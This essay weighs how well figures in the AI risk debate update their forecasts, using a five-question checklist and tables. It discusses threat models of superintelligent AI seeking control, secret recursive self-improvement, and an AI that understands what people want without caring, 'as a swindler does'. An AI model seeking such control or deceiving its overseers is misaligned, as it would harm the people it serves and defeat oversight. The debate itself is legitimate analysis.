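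Persistence is also easier to defend when people investigate the result they doubt. As a student in Vienna, Feyerabend looked forward to exposing the physicist Felix Ehrenhaft, who had a reputation as a charlatan. He later helped set up Ehrenhaft's experiments for a meeting in 1949. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox physicists there ridiculed the results as a mere *Dreckeffekt*, or "dirt effect". They may well have been right to keep their theories, and physicists never accepted Ehrenhaft's claims. But people learned more when the OPERA team looked for the fault in its own experiment and found the cable than they could have learned from ridicule.

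### A checklist, strongest test first

These questions are ordered by how hard they are to pass for someone who is protecting a view, starting with the hardest. They are fair only if the person has seen evidence strong enough that it should have shifted their view.

1. Did the person say in advance what result would change their credence, and then change it when the result came?
2. When a forecast fails, do they lose confidence, or do they offer an excuse they would not accept from an opponent?
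3. Have they worked on the facts that most favour the other side, and has that work led to new predictions that came true?
4. Would their opponents accept their summary of the opposing case?
5. Are they more confident about some parts of their argument than others, and does their overall confidence fit the parts?

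## The signs applied to both sides of the AI risk dispute

People on both sides of the AI risk dispute have published enough for an outsider to answer much of the checklist. The outsider can't tell from their writings and actions what they were thinking, and a person may do well on one question and badly on another.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares

Yudkowsky has warned about AI since the early 2000s, and Soares joined him at MIRI in 2014. They claim in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. The wording implies that a much better understanding of AI would change their minds, but it doesn't specify how much better. Another year without a catastrophe would not count against their claim, because it applies only once somebody has built superintelligence.

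On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky called this the "coal mine canary" that people had named most often over three decades. He argued that the methods should work for anything a computer can test, including making better AI. The post shows little about how he responds to evidence, because he cites no estimate he had made earlier of how much such a proof would change his view, and someone already close to certain has little room to become more alarmed.

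In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought neural networks would become. His picture of how AI would arrive had failed, yet he was more pessimistic than before. He had a reason for this, although it looks like a bad sign. In a 2008 book chapter he had already complained that neural networks are opaque and that their inventors had not been thinking about the long-term problem of making AI safe, so he had reason to worry more when those networks succeeded.

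MIRI also admitted in 2020 that its main research push of the previous few years had largely failed, and in 2024 it shifted its main effort to policy and public communication. Max Harms, who works at MIRI on alignment (giving AI the values its makers intend), says the authors are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none.

How much that failure should count depends on how good MIRI's chances were. Suppose its researchers had a 50% chance of success if the problem was manageable and 5% if it was extremely hard. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, in favour of "extremely hard", which would raise someone's probability that the problem is extremely hard from 50% to about 66%. If they had only a 10% chance even on a manageable problem, the ratio is about 1.06 and the same person should barely change their estimate. The second case seems to me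 closer to the truth, because MIRI was a small group working on a new subject.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book, called its authors overconfident, and put the risk at 2.6%. The reviewer reached this figure by multiplying five steps:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

These are the chances that people build such AI, that ordinary training fails to make it safe, that better methods fail too, that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and that it can defeat humanity. Harms replied that this kind of arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely, including survival, since a 99% chance of surviving each year leaves a 63% chance of disaster over a century. The warning about multiplying steps is fair, but the reviewer had already made each step conditional on the earlier ones. Harms and the reviewer really disagree about particular steps, especially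 the 70% chance that ordinary training works.

Harms asked the reviewer to check his paraphrase of the five steps, and the reviewer agreed it was accurate. Harms later added a note admitting that he might have misread one of the steps and that much of his reply to it might fail. This is good conduct on Harms's part, not the authors'. He also says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error. He answers the charge of overconfidence by saying that the reviewer knows almost nothing about the experience behind the authors' confidence. Other readers don't know about that experience either, which is a good reason not to adopt the authors' confidence.

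In their online supplement *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments and to treat any explanation of the disagreement as "an afterthought". This is good advice, and it protects their critics as much as it protects them. They then argue that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. They admit that this doesn't establish their thesis. Their use of the disagreement as evidence is reasonable as long as a consensus that AI is safe would have counted against them.

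Their summary of the other side is poor, though. They imagine physicists who grow nuclear bombs without understanding them. A third of these physicists dissent from the warnings, replying only that the idea sounds ridiculous and that doomsayers shouldn't hold up progress. LeCun would not accept this as a summary of his case, which rests on gradual engineering and on good AIs restraining bad ones.

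### Yann LeCun

In May 2024 LeCun wrote that before anyone rushed to control AI much smarter than people, somebody should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. This comes close to naming a result that would change his mind, but he gave no test for whether a system is smarter than a cat. A cat can jump onto a shelf it has never seen, and Claude can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Without a test, LeCun and his critics could argue indefinitely about whether the cat or Claude is smarter.

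In July 2026 he still considered language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). 박 reported that he said in Seoul that October that today's AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. The exception matters because his earlier forecast about text-only models soon proved wrong.

The exception could be an honest revision or a way of protecting the original claim. It would be easier to tell if LeCun had explained why those two subjects are different and which subjects AI will not master next. The article from Seoul reports no such explanation. One possible explanation is that computers can check proofs and run code, so developers can train AI on a huge number of right and wrong answers. If that is the reason, AI should stay weak where answers can't be checked automatically, and others could see whether LeCun was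 wrong about that.

LeCun also told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, the evidence that most alarmed the other side. He blames the incidents on bad engineering and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had just named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. The two agree that the weakness exists, but LeCun's explanation of past incidents doesn't resolve whether the companies will fix it before their systems become more dangerous.

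*Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) reports that in June LeCun compared blocking an AI for being dangerous to medieval obscurantism. That conflicts with his favourite comparison, between AI and jets, because aviation regulators ground aircraft they believe to be dangerous. In Seoul he dismissed the idea of a sudden takeover, but many people who are concerned about AI don't hold that view, since they expect rapid but continuous progress.

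LeCun's confidence is also hard to reconcile with the steps of the argument. He expects human-level AI eventually and has put the risk below 0.01%. If such AI is nearly certain to arrive, the chance that it has dangerous goals and the chance that people or other AIs then fail to stop it must multiply to less than 0.01%. For example, if one is 1%, the other must be below 1%. LeCun accepts that engineers will sometimes get the safeguards wrong, so he must be extremely sure that people or other AIs would stop a dangerous AI. His published arguments make this plausible, but they don't justify that much certainty.

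The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), himself a sceptic, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a responsible sceptic accepts that AI's abilities are growing fast, doesn't deny abilities it already has, and allows that the other side may be right. LeCun partly meets the first two conditions by making an exception for mathematics and software, but his "zero concerns" hardly allows that the other side may be right.

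### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two groups published very different views of AI's future. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

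Members of both groups met at a workshop in July 2025, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement. Both groups thought that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. They also thought that strong AGI, their term for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

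Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Each group could therefore correct the other's account of its position, which is close to the best possible result on that test.

But if both groups expect the same events until 2029, those events have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't show which group is right. A reader of the statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors said they were working together on measurements that would help.

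Narayanan and Kapoor said that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They had also written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He then argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medicines, for instance, still need years of clinical trials.

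This position is consistent, but if it is wrong, showing that could take a long time. AI self-improvement would refute it only if the wider economy then changed quickly, and by then a warning would be of little use.

Narayanan's claim about creativity is easier to test. He said in the same talk that language models seemed nowhere near the great human feats of connecting apparently unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He called his explanations hypotheses that needed testing. The Riemann proof arrived four months later as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Narayanan could reply that proofs are the kind of checkable work at which he expected AI to excel. But if mathematicians find a surprising connection between fields in the proof, his hypothesis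 will be hard to defend.

Narayanan's team is also running a test that could count against his view. The team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem whose solution hasn't been published, and the researchers who solved it judge the results. He and Kapoor have also declined to use evidence that seemed to favour them. When GPT-5 disappointed many users, some readers moved towards their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told those readers that they might not have understood the view.

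The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times. The table uses three milestones from the joint statement and the group's later updates. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that would let the company dismiss its human researchers as well.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
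|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

They moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and gave reasons each time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. It also counts the confidence of some researchers at AI companies as weak evidence for earlier dates, and says that if nobody at those companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

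In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their group's own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error, and admitted that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. They also wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure public attention. That may be true, but a reader should keep count of such excuses. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

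The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They published quickly and asked readers to correct any mistakes. In August, Lifland had written that he was glad he kept his date for a superhuman coder at 2030 although his old model gave 2028. The new forecast undercuts that statement, because by November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

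All three of the 2026 revisions brought the dates forward. Forecasters who use their evidence fully should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly. Three is not a long run, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. The revisions concern when AI will reach certain abilities, so they are good evidence of how this group handles forecasts about timing, but little evidence of how it handles the question of extinction.

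The two groups' forecasts for the next year are now much further apart than they were in November 2025. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the *AI 2027* group should lose confidence, unless the cause is a deliberate slowdown, which its forecast assumed would not happen.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they began to warn about them. In 2015 Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, *The New Yorker* reported. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more.

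His main reason was technical. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it all by exchanging the numbers that store it, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. He had also noticed that language models contained far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain, so he suspected that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. These reasons support the claim that AI could become smarter than people, but they don't show that it would harm them. For that, he relied on the more familiar argument that a capable system with almost any goal would seek more control.

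Bengio changed his mind the same year. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within two decades, perhaps a few years. He has written that he knew the arguments about AI risk earlier but did not take them seriously enough, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. In 2024 he published long replies to the main objections, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own.

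Their critics accepted that AI had improved but denied that this made it an existential threat. In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto. Mitchell had earlier objected that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what people meant by their instructions. The usual reply is that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a swindler does. That refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees safety, but it leaves open how likely a badly motivated AI is.

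Critics also point to Hinton's record. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown instead, partly because faster scans increased demand. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He admitted an error, but the rest of his reply is the "right but early" defence, and even the ten-year limit has now passed. The episode is a good reason to distrust his timelines, including the alarming ones.

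Both men changed their minds late, in public, and against the interests of the field they had helped to create, which is evidence that they are open-minded. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because someone surprised by ChatGPT could overreact.

### The cases side by side

The table's answers to the five questions are based only on the conduct described here and in earlier discussions of the same people. "Not enough evidence" means that this conduct does not support an answer either way.

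| | Named a result, then moved | Lost confidence after a failed forecast | Worked on the other side's best facts | Summarised the other side fairly | Confidence varies by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Partly: better understanding, with no threshold | Partly: admitted surprises, but grew more pessimistic | Not enough evidence | No, in the supplement on expert disagreement | Yes: sure of the outcome, unsure of the date |
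| LeCun | Partly: a design smarter than a cat, with no test | Partly: now exempts mathematics and software | Partly: explained the break-in, but not future ones | No, in his 2026 remarks | Doubtful: admits errors but puts the risk near zero |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Named one; it has not arrived | Not enough evidence | Yes: testing AI on unpublished research | Yes, in the joint statement | Yes |
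| *AI 2027* authors | Yes, on timing | Yes, on timing | Partly: graded their misses | Yes, in the joint statement | Yes, on timing |
| Hinton | Moved in 2023; not enough evidence of a result named beforehand | Partly: admitted the radiology error | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence | Yes: calls such estimates guesses |
| Bengio | Moved in 2023; not enough evidence of a result named beforehand | Not enough evidence | Yes: answered the main objections | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |

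Adding up the rows would not give a fair score. The *AI 2027* team makes dated forecasts every few months, so it has had many more chances to pass the first two tests than Bengio has. A person who never makes a clear forecast can't fail the second test, and should get no credit for that.

### Money, status and group loyalty

People on each side often attack the other side's motives instead of applying these tests. LeCun told Forlini that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that young researchers who resign in alarm know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous, and that those who claim to give up money already have their stock options. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it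 safe.

There is money on both sides. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI's dangers, launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five US states, SpaceWar reported. LeCun was raising $1 billion for a rival approach to AI when he warned that the leading AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Investors who believe language models are a dead end are more likely to fund his alternative.

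The accusations sometimes conflict. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence serves the companies' leaders, while LeCun calls their warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Either could be right about particular people. But a critic who used whichever accusation fit could explain away any warning, whether it helped or hurt the speaker.

A motive affects how much to trust a person's word. Suppose an executive would call a product safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 90% of the time if it wasn't. The statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost worthless as evidence of safety. It would be evidence of danger only if the executive was more likely to call the product safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe, and few people lie that consistently. The right response to a strong motive is therefore to return to what one believed before the person spoke and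 look for better evidence.

Jordan's point about stock options is useful for judging Jacob Coxon's sincerity. The more he gave up by leaving Anthropic, the stronger the evidence that he is sincere, but this has no bearing on whether his warning is true.

An argument that others can check doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had to trust him, because independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed every step. Few arguments about AI risk are so easy to check, and the speaker's motive matters most when they depend on private data, a selection of examples, or the speaker's own judgement.

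Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead faced this problem when they used surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their programming. The estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and they thought employees probably exaggerated. They looked at the trend as well as the level. The reported gain above normal speed rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. If employees had always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would have risen from 0.125 to 1.5, also a factor of 12. A steady exaggeration would therefore not have created the trend, though a growing one could have. METR's study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
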